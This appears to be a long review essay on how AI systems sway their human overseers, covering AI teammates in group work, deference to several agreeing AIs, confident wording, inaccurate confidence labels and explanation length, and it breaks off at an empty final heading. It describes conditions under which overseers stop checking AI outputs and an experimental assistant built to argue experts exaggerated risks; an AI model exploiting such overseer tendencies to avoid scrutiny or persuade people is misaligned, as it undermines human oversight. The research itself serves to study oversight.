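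The closest evidence of a babble effect is a correlation in *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which followed 17 student teams that worked with the same AI teammate over five weeks. The software held the agent to about 30% of the turns, but how much it contributed varied between sessions, and students rated it more helpful when it contributed more. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. Students may have mistaken quantity for quality. However, certain events triggered the agent to speak, such as a group agreeing too quickly, so it may have contributed more when there was more for it to do. The helpfulness ratings also don't show whether students followed the agent.

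In the same study, students' opinions of an AI agent diverged from their opinions of the team it joined. One version of the agent challenged quick agreement, while the other invited quiet members to contribute and could not propose solutions. Students rated the inviting version less helpful throughout, but its teams began with lower ratings of their own collaboration than the other teams and ended with higher ones. The agent may deserve little credit for this. Teams that rated it less helpful improved more, with a correlation of 0.64, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that students may have bonded while coping with a teammate that some described as an "annoying cheerleader". Seventeen teams are too few to tell whether that explanation is right. Either way, a low rating doesn't show that an AI member had no effect on the group.

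An AI can also change a discussion without changing its outcome. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 students discuss whose safety a self-driving car should put first. Some groups had three students, and others had two students and an AI posing as human. Groups with an AI kept closer to the topic, and a supportive AI led to more claims that came with both reasons and qualifications. But the students' final decisions depended mainly on the views they had started with. The students didn't know they were talking to an AI, so they can't have discounted its views for that reason. The AI may have had little effect on their decisions partly because its turns were limited. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and let the AI reply only half the time.

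A companion experiment, *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, gave 97 groups the creative task of inventing a film plot. A contrarian AI made most of the challenges to other people's ideas, but it gained little from being the most forceful contributor. Its teammates were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up, and their plots were no more creative.

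An AI can also affect a group through how it treats people, regardless of how long its messages are. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), adding AI participants left fewer contributions unanswered and broadened the range of topics people raised. *Raising Stars* reports that a robot's apparent liking for one team member influenced which human emerged as leader, so a machine can evidently affect who leads without becoming the leader.

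### Several AIs that agree

A person consulting several AI systems is in a situation closer to a group discussion. Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 yes-or-no predictions. Depending on the task, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want to meet a date again. They answered on their own, read each AI's prediction and short explanation, then answered again. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

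Adding AIs did not reliably make people more likely to switch to the AIs' majority view, and agreement among the AIs mattered far more than their number. In the income task, people who disagreed with the advice switched in 54% of cases with one AI, 64% with three and 60% with five. Differences by number of AIs were not statistically significant in any of the tasks.

| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
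| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Some of this deference was earned, because the AIs were more often right when they all agreed. But unanimity also led people to give up correct answers. When three AIs agreed in the income task, people switched in 90% of the cases where the AIs were right and 79% of those where they were wrong. When the AIs split, the figures were 46% and 40%. If a switch counts as acceptance, unanimity made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 0.15 to 0.48) and much more willing to accept either (c fell from +0.18 to −1.04).

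The conformity seems to have been mostly informational. Participants gave average ratings between about 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 when asked whether the AIs felt pushy or put pressure on them. Giving the AIs names, photographs of faces and a conversational style had no significant effect on switching. If deference depended on the AIs seeming like colleagues, these changes should have increased it.

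With three AIs, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching in all three tasks. With five, it did so in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task. An overseer who works alone with one system has no such dissenter, and consulting three systems provides one only if they make different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose AIs with varied predictions, but several commercial products may run on the same underlying model and agree for that reason alone.

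Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied what happens when many agents share one model. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which randomly paired players each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. Players earned more the more similar their sentences were. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were playing. The researchers compared groups with 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 agents, and measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions.

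Three agents raised consensus by 8% compared with the all-human group. Eight agents lowered it by 23% and twelve by 14.5%, because neither the humans nor the agents fully adapted to the other. With eighteen agents, consensus recovered to slightly above the all-human level, but it formed around the agents' descriptions. In every group with eight or more agents, humans moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the reverse. The group with three agents, where humans led the consensus, tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit, while the group with eighteen settled on triangles and squares.

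After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Other things being equal, willingness was 0.46 points lower when they thought the partner was an AI. It rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer a description was to the group's usual wording. With three to twelve agents, people preferred descriptions from partners they thought were human, but with eighteen the preference reversed, by 0.88 points. So people may stop favoring partners they think are human when AIs are the majority.

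The reversal rests on the six humans in that group. Each proportion of agents was tested in only one group, so a quirk of that group could look like an effect of the proportion. Some people may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description. The game paid players to match each other, so adopting the majority's wording was the sensible strategy even for players who thought it was bad. The game also had no correct answer, whereas an overseer has to find out whether an output is correct.

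### Number, length and being first

These experiments let us separate some of the ways an AI could gain influence. The effect of numbers is the best established, provided that the AIs agree. Consistency adds to it. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents to stick to their own wording, the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the vocabulary, but consensus fell by 9.6%.

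There is much less evidence that volume of text matters. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants received about five times as much explanation from five AIs as from one, but did not reliably switch more often. However, larger panels also disagreed more often, which would have hidden some of any effect of length. Chen and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of added length raised willingness to adopt a description by 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.21). That range includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as that of matching the group's wording. Every description was a single sentence, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a ten-page report.

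Being first may influence an overseer more than either. Someone who reads a model's draft before forming a view may never think of the alternatives. Neither experiment could detect this, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered before they saw any advice, and Chen and colleagues' players wrote their sentences before seeing their partners'. The AI in Choi and colleagues' teams often did propose the first way of organising the task, but it also wrote most of the words, so the effect of proposing early can't be separated from the effect of length. If the influence comes from being first, a short draft could influence an overseer as much as a long one.

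### Whether "leadership" is the right word

A leader usually directs other people, who recognise the leader's position. In the largest experiment on human-AI teams, the humans did most of the directing. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or with an agent running on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those working with an AI recognised it.

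People sent 56% more messages when their partner was an AI, so the AI did not silence them. A larger share of those messages concerned the task, and many were instructions or suggestions. Participants left 58% of the text writing to an AI partner. The average in human pairs is necessarily 50%, because both partners are counted. Participants also delegated more around the times they praised the AI's work, which suggests that they were responding to what it produced.

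Some of that reliance was justified. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, although they scored the images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral showed a sample of the advertisements nearly five million times on the social media platform X, the two kinds of team did about equally well. The agents took on a larger share of the writing but did not gain the right to decide when an advertisement was finished.

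Students in Choi and colleagues' study likewise treated the AI as a "secretary", a low-status role, once they had identified it, often by its flat tone and long messages. They asked it to keep the list and remind them what was left. But they also asked it to confirm whether particular items were important, and a secretary who decides what goes on the list has real influence over the decision. Choi and colleagues concluded that the students did less of the reasoning themselves.

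The case for calling this leadership is strongest where agents outnumber people. Participants in Chen and colleagues' game gave AI higher ratings for leading the group to its final description when there were eighteen agents than when there were three, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). Those playing with eighteen agents also agreed less with the description their group had reached.

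For a single AI working with an overseer, "influence" is the more accurate word. The model affects the content of the work, often because a person has asked for its help, but the person keeps the formal power to decide. This influence can be hard for the person to notice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants who saw an AI's reasons described it as a guide towards the "correct" answer, yet felt the decision was still their own. If overseers feel the same way, their answers about whether an AI led them will understate its influence.

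## Confident language and the cost of checking it

An overseer who works alone with one AI system can notice how sure its answers sound, but not how colleagues react to them. Experiments with human advisers suggest that confident advice influences people most when they can't easily find out whether the adviser is right. Confidence also makes people less inclined to check, so the errors that sound most certain are the most likely to go unchecked.

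### Why people trust a confident adviser

The confidence heuristic gets its name from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely 24 stocks were to rise. The advisers agreed on the direction of every stock and were right about 18. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was about 15 percentage points more confident each time, giving an 80% chance, for example, where the first gave 65%. Two-thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a press release from Wake Forest University, which employed one of the researchers.

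Price and Stone also found that students thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions, although the advisers had made the same number. Overseers could similarly remember a confident AI system as being right more often than it was, which would make their personal experience with it a poor safeguard.

A less damning explanation for the preference is that the students may have judged the advisers one stock at a time, without using confidence as a shortcut. Suppose the calibrated adviser gives every stock a 75% chance of rising, the overconfident one gives 90%, and 18 of the 24 stocks rise. The calibrated adviser is more accurate overall, with an average squared error of 0.19 against 0.21, but the overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome for each of the 18 stocks that rise. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*,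 also point out that the students seem to have had no money at stake, and so had little reason to track accuracy carefully.

Similar errors occur in groups that work together. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, examined dominance, the tendency to be assertive and take charge. In the second of their two studies, according to the psychology website PsyBlog, groups solved maths problems. The more dominant members gained influence because the others mistakenly thought they were better at the task. Anderson told Human Resource Executive Online, as Management-Issues reports in *survival of the loudest*, that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two quarters were equally competent.

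The groups in the maths study also kept the first answer anyone proposed 94% of the time, which is relevant to the earlier suggestion that an AI system's draft may influence an overseer by coming first. But groups should keep a first answer that is right, so we can't treat the 94% as a measure of deference without knowing how many of those answers were wrong. Dominant members also spoke up more, so the study can't separate the effect of sounding sure from the effect of talking a lot.

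Anderson and Brion (2010), in *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups*, came closer to isolating confidence. They defined overconfidence as believing that one ranks higher in ability than one does, and measured it by comparing people's guesses about their rank with their scores. In two studies, pairs of people judged strangers' personalities from photographs. Overconfident people gained more status than people who judged themselves accurately, because their partners overestimated their competence. In one of these studies the researchers manipulated confidence, which is good evidence that it caused the gain. A third study followed teams for 15 weeks and found that the advantage lasted. An expanded version of the research, *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, appeared in 2012.

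Confidence may lose little of its influence in text, even though text can't convey a loud voice or emphatic gestures. Sah and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek in which written statements of confidence influenced people more than any other factor, even when adviser and advisee met face to face.

### When confident people turn out to be wrong

According to the calibration hypothesis, confidence makes people more credible only while it seems justified. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with eyewitness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that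 day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argued in a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, that people assume others are well calibrated until the evidence contradicts it. This account reflects better on human judgement than one in which people apply a shortcut regardless of the evidence. When there is no evidence, though, both accounts predict that people will favour the confident person.

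Confidence is sometimes a good guide to accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on police line-ups and concluded that witnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, provided that the police run the line-up properly. Low-confidence identifications are much more likely to be wrong. A juror therefore has good reason to give more weight to a confident identification made under those conditions, and the witness has earned that influence.

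The calibration hypothesis seems to conflict with the research on groups. If people punish unjustified confidence, the overconfident members of the 15-week teams should have lost their advantage, and Price and Stone's students should have turned against the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results depended on how easily people could compare confidence with accuracy. In the witness experiments, the researchers told people about the mistake. Price and Stone's students, who watched two advisers assess 24 stocks, would have had to keep track of the results themselves.

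### Free, missing and costly feedback

In the first of Sah and colleagues' two studies, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound ranges, from 90 to 230 pounds. An adviser then named one range and said how confident they were in it, and participants could revise their estimates. Participants believed the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so they had good reason to listen. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a prize draw.

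The researchers gave each participant a fictional adviser and varied the adviser's confidence and accuracy independently. The adviser was either confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%), and either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For five more photographs, every adviser gave correct advice without stating a confidence level, and participants received no feedback.

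The researchers measured influence with a formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose someone puts 80% of their confidence on the range around 165 pounds and 20% on the range around 175. Their first estimate is 0.8 × 165 + 0.2 × 175 = 167 pounds. If the adviser says 195 and the person moves to 188, they have moved 21 of the 28 pounds towards the advice, so their score is 0.75. Because the formula ignores direction, someone who moved 21 pounds away from the advice would get the same score.

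Participants also rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale, and the ratings followed the calibration hypothesis. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they weren't, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they weren't. Accurate advice had more influence than inaccurate advice, with a weight of 0.84 compared with 0.54, but confidence made no significant difference to influence.

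The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied how hard it was to learn whether the adviser had been right. One group got this feedback for free, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect estimate earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility: confident adviser | Credibility: unconfident adviser | Weight of advice: confident adviser | Weight of advice: unconfident adviser |
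| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a ticket | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, neither difference in the table is significant, but inaccurate advisers again scored lower if they were confident (2.39 against 2.98), a penalty the averages don't show. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and gave more weight to the confident ones, right or wrong. With costly feedback, participants did not rate confident advisers as significantly more credible but still followed them more, an influence that a survey of trust would have missed.

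Participants also bought less feedback about confident advisers. They could buy it up to five times, and on average bought it 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was not. Participants who never bought any gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unconfident advice 0.42. Those who bought some weighted the two almost equally, at 0.67 and 0.68. Buying feedback may have made people less susceptible to the adviser's tone, or people who were less easily impressed may have been more willing to buy it.

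The study largely reconciles the two ideas, since confident advisers lose credibility when their mistakes are plain to see but keep their influence when finding the mistakes costs something. Two features of the study may exaggerate this contrast. It analysed each kind of feedback separately, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether feedback changed the effect of confidence. Also, an adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is unusually easy to catch.

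### Which overseers can check cheaply

Sah and colleagues give weather forecasters as an example of advisers whose record is easy to consult. Management consultants are harder to assess, because their predictions tend to be vague and conditional and take a long time to come true. Likewise, an AI system's record is easy for some overseers to check and hard for others.

A programmer whose tests run automatically after every change finds mistakes with almost no effort, at least those the tests cover. So does a mathematician whose software checks each step of a formal proof. Mistakes in these settings show up within minutes, however confident the accompanying explanation sounds.

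Many other overseers have to spend their own time on each check. The official with the report on nurse shortages would need a week to look up its references. A doctor who signs a generated letter may have to reread the patient's record to confirm it, and might never hear about an omission. Raters who compare answers for a developer may never learn which answer was correct, so they are closer to the participants who got no feedback.

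It can be sensible to check confident answers less. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *L* the cost of letting an error through and *c* the cost of a check that would certainly find it, checking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and an undetected error wastes two hours. Checking saves time on average if the answer has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. An overseer who puts that chance at 5% for confident answers and 20% for hedged ones should check only the hedged ones. This is efficient if the tone reflects the system's accuracy. But if 15% of the confident answers are wrong, each skipped check saves ten minutes and wastes an average of 18.

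An overseer who follows this policy will have trouble discovering the mistake. They check only hedged answers, so they will find errors only there, and their experience will seem to confirm that confident answers are safe. Occasional spot checks can still miss the errors in confident answers. If 15% of those answers are wrong, an overseer who checks ten of them has about a one in five chance of finding no errors. Developers also update their models, so evidence about last year's version may not apply to this year's.

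### How people respond to a model's wording

Language models can signal confidence with epistemic markers, phrases such as "I think it's" or "it's definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how well these markers matched accuracy and how people responded to them. They tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, in five languages. Models rarely use epistemic markers unless asked, so the prompts included examples of certain and uncertain phrasing. Human annotators classified GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and a program trained on their judgements did the same for Llama's.

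To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in English and in their other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. This is similar to an overseer's choice about whether to check, although participants could judge the answer only by its wording.

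| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: all answers that were wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: all answers that were wrong | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| People who relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

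Strong wording was a somewhat useful cue in GPT-4o's answers, where the error rate was seven or eight points lower than usual when the model used it. In the smaller Llama model's answers, it was nearly useless. An overseer can't tell these cases apart from the words alone, because "I am 100% sure" reads the same whichever model produced it. The error rates are out of date, since these models are from 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes on exam questions of this kind. The rates also don't measure how well newer models' wording matches their accuracy on harder work.

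Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying the share of people who rely on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5%, in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which may not hold once they can read the whole answer. It also covers only strongly worded answers. These made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers, so about 3% of all its English answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on.

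"Overreliance" is also a debatable description of some of these results. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so relying on them for a difficult trivia question is reasonable unless the answer is very easy to look up. Relying on the smaller Llama model in German would be a serious mistake, because more than three-quarters of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Participants didn't know which model they were using, so they couldn't have adjusted how much they relied on it.

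Hedging reduced reliance, but by different amounts in different languages. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its markers were weak, which matches how Japanese speakers tend to write. Yet bilingual participants relied more on Japanese answers than English ones, whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong. They may have read a Japanese "I think" as politeness rather than doubt. A developer who set the amount of hedging by testing English speakers could therefore misjudge its effect on speakers of other languages.

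Removing the strong words wouldn't solve the problem either. People tend to rely even more on a statement with no confidence marker than on one with a strong marker, so a model can seem certain without claiming to be. Overseers may see unmarked statements more often, since models seldom mention their confidence unless asked. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues varied both confident wording and explanation length, and its main lesson is about length.

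### When confidence labels are wrong

Some systems display a confidence level beside each answer, which could help overseers decide what to check. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when these labels are inaccurate. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI solved about half of the puzzles. People in an earlier pilot solved only about 26% without help, so the advice was usually worth considering.

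The AI's confidence labels were calibrated for eight puzzles, with high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. They were reversed for seven puzzles and medium for the other five. Advice with calibrated labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with reversed labels raised it by only two.

When the labels were reversed, people more often gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, and more often kept a wrong answer when the suggestion was right. Fregosi and colleagues measured each mistake with an index that compares how often people made it with how often they avoided it. The first index rose from 0.14 to 0.46. The second rose from 0.54 to 6.29, which means that people went from usually accepting a correction to usually rejecting it. Low confidence in right answers therefore did at least as much damage as high confidence in wrong ones.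 Making a model hedge everything would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

Participants rated the advice slightly more useful when its label was calibrated (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match. A simpler explanation that fits most of the results is that people followed suggestions with high-confidence labels and ignored those with low-confidence labels, which works well when the labels are right and badly when they are reversed. Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

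Reversed labels are an extreme case because they steer readers towards the wrong answers. A model that sounds sure of everything doesn't do that, though it gives readers no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), cited by Fregosi and colleagues, even found that making an AI seem more confident than it should be can improve people's decisions under some conditions. This is plausible where people are reluctant to take good advice, as they were in the pooled data described earlier. But exaggerating an AI's confidence would be a poor policy when the overseer's job is to catch its errors.

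### Uncertainty that makes advice more persuasive

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that advisers did not lose influence by admitting uncertainty, which suggests that people don't simply dislike it. They ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Participants forecast sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's preferences, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

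In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The result did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether participants knew how well the adviser had done before. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. People may not believe an adviser who claims to know exactly how a game will end, and those whose own guess falls outside the interval may conclude that they are wrong.

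This qualifies the confidence heuristic without contradicting it. The unconfident adviser in the weight-guessing task was only 30% sure of a narrow range, which suggests little knowledge. An adviser who is 75% sure of a wide range admits that the future is uncertain but sounds well informed about how uncertain it is. The comparisons also differed, since Gaertig and Simmons compared an interval with a bare best guess, whereas Sah and colleagues compared high stated confidence with low.

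An admission of uncertainty can therefore be a reason for an overseer to rely on an answer as well as to check it. The extra influence was reasonable in these experiments because the researchers based the intervals on real evidence, such as past results, betting odds and published pandemic models. A language model can produce an equally precise range without such evidence, and the overseer would have to check where the numbers came from to tell.

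## Length of answers and belief in them

People are more confident in an answer when its explanation is longer, even if the extra text doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. Research on political persuasion suggests this is partly because longer answers usually contain more claims, and people find many claims persuasive whether or not the claims are true. There is much less evidence that reviewers looking for errors miss more of them in longer answers.

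### Words, padding and claims

Length and verbosity don't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Persuasion researchers measure this by counting the claims that someone could check against a source. They often call this count "information density", although it is a total, not a rate. An answer with 30 claims in 1,500 words therefore scores higher than one with 10 claims in 300 words, even though it has fewer claims per word.

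Extra claims may give a reader reason to believe an answer if they are true and relevant, but padding does not. An experiment that lengthens an answer by adding reasons therefore can't isolate the effect of length itself.

In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for introducing a new exam. Students who would never have to take the exam agreed more when they read nine arguments, even weak ones. Students who might have to take it paid attention to quality, so additional weak arguments did not persuade them.

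Overseers, like the students facing the exam, have a reason to pay attention. But attention only helps people who can tell a weak argument from a strong one, and overseers working outside their field often can't.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on whether the length of a language model's answers affects how much people believe them. Of the 301 participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations, and 179 saw explanations whose length and confidence the researchers controlled. Each participant read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

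In the controlled experiments, the model chose an answer and then presented it in nine versions. Each version began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and each of these was paired with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median long version had 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o, and the median short version had between 24 and 34. The version without an explanation had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Each participant saw only one version of any given question.

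In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference versus no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare answers. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't mean that the difference is large.

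The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Mean AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference. Longer explanations raised belief in right and wrong answers alike. Since the answer was the same at every length, the added confidence was unearned under the test described earlier.

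The bare answers gave no reasons, and it is sensible to put more trust in someone who gives reasons. Comparing the long and short explanations is more informative because both gave some reasons, but the long ones probably contained more reasons as well as more words. An experiment by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), cited by Steyvers and colleagues, comes closer to isolating length. People found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive, although the information was the same.

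Participants also had little means of checking the model's answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers told those who judged trivia answers not to look them up. On the exam questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

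The models are now old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got 45% of its set wrong, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 37%. Participants believed too many of these answers, but the same level of trust might have been about right with a newer model or easier questions. This objection applies less to the finding about length, because that finding compares different explanations of the same answer. However, the experiment can't rule out that a newer model's long explanations would help readers spot mistakes.

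### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did. Those probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 for the exam questions and 0.78 for trivia, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether more accurate wording could pass some of this information on. If *p* is the probability the model assigns to its answer, their rule was

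- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are cut-offs that the researchers chose. They did not show the matched explanations to new participants. Instead, they went back to the judgements they already had and kept only those in which the wording happened to fit the rule.

In these selected judgements, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. A participant who read that the model was not sure had good reason to doubt its answer, but usually didn't know a better one. An overseer may have more options, such as looking the answer up or passing it to a specialist, so the same warning could be more useful at work than in the experiment.

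### Catching errors in short and long answers

Overseers must reject wrong outputs as well as state how much they believe an answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 outputs from GPT-5. Each output analysed a problem from a critical-thinking test and ended with a yes or no. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion to the wrong one and left the reasoning intact. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length afterwards.

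The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows convert the estimates into the measures of discrimination and response bias introduced earlier.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs caught | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct outputs accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
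| Response bias, c | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.66 |

Participants were most likely to catch an error in an output of medium length. They were about as inclined to accept short outputs as long ones. If length itself made people defer, they should have become steadily more inclined to accept outputs as length increased.

The differences may be partly luck. The interval for medium outputs starts at 36%, so it overlaps the other two, which reach 42% and 49%. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between medium and short outputs about 2% of the time, and one as large as that between medium and long about 7% of the time. These percentages are probably too low, because the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others but apparently not for some people being better judges.

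A more basic flaw is that Friedman and colleagues did not assign lengths at random. No problem had both a short and a long version, and the seven wrong outputs were spread over three groups, an average of fewer than three per group. One unusually obvious mistake among the medium outputs could have produced much of the advantage. Longer outputs also took more time to read, so any effect of length could come from fatigue.

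The kind of error also matters. Every wrong output contained sound reasoning followed by a conclusion that contradicted it, and some participants noticed the switch at the end. Length may well make it harder to find other errors, such as a false date or an invented court case in the middle of a report. When the outputs were short, participants accepted about three in four of the conclusions that contradicted the reasoning directly above them.

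### Extra words without extra arguments

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a study of personalised AI advice, gives some reason to doubt that padding an answer makes people believe it more. In the study, 407 people read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant's arguments came from a fixed list that was the same for everyone.

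The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether it related its arguments to the participant's job or hobbies. These personal references and analogies added about 21 words to answers that otherwise averaged 98, without adding anything about the budget. They measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Average words per answer | Fall in confidence in the experts |
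| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, no personal references | 98 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, with personal references | 119 | 4.4 |
| Warm, no personal references | 98 | 4.0 |
| Warm, with personal references | 119 | 8.2 |

The neutral assistant was less persuasive with the additional words than without them. Irrelevant material may have diluted its argument, but the same number of extra words did not reduce the warm assistant's influence, so length can't explain the whole pattern. The differences in confidence also did not carry over into decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no significant difference between versions.

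Yazan and colleagues also added length to their statistical model of persuasion, and it did not predict how much people were persuaded. This is weak evidence that length has no effect, because most of the variation in length came from the personal references. The model therefore couldn't separate the effect of 21 extra words from the effect of reading about one's own hobby. When the researchers included length, the estimated effect of the references shrank by about a third and was no longer significant, as tends to happen when two causes occur together.

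Comparing people who saw the same version of the assistant avoids that problem, but answer length hardly varied within each version, with a standard deviation of only five to nine words, so people had little difference to respond to. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly give people padded or unpadded versions of the same neutral answer, with a gap much larger than 21 words.

### Whether longer answers are more often correct

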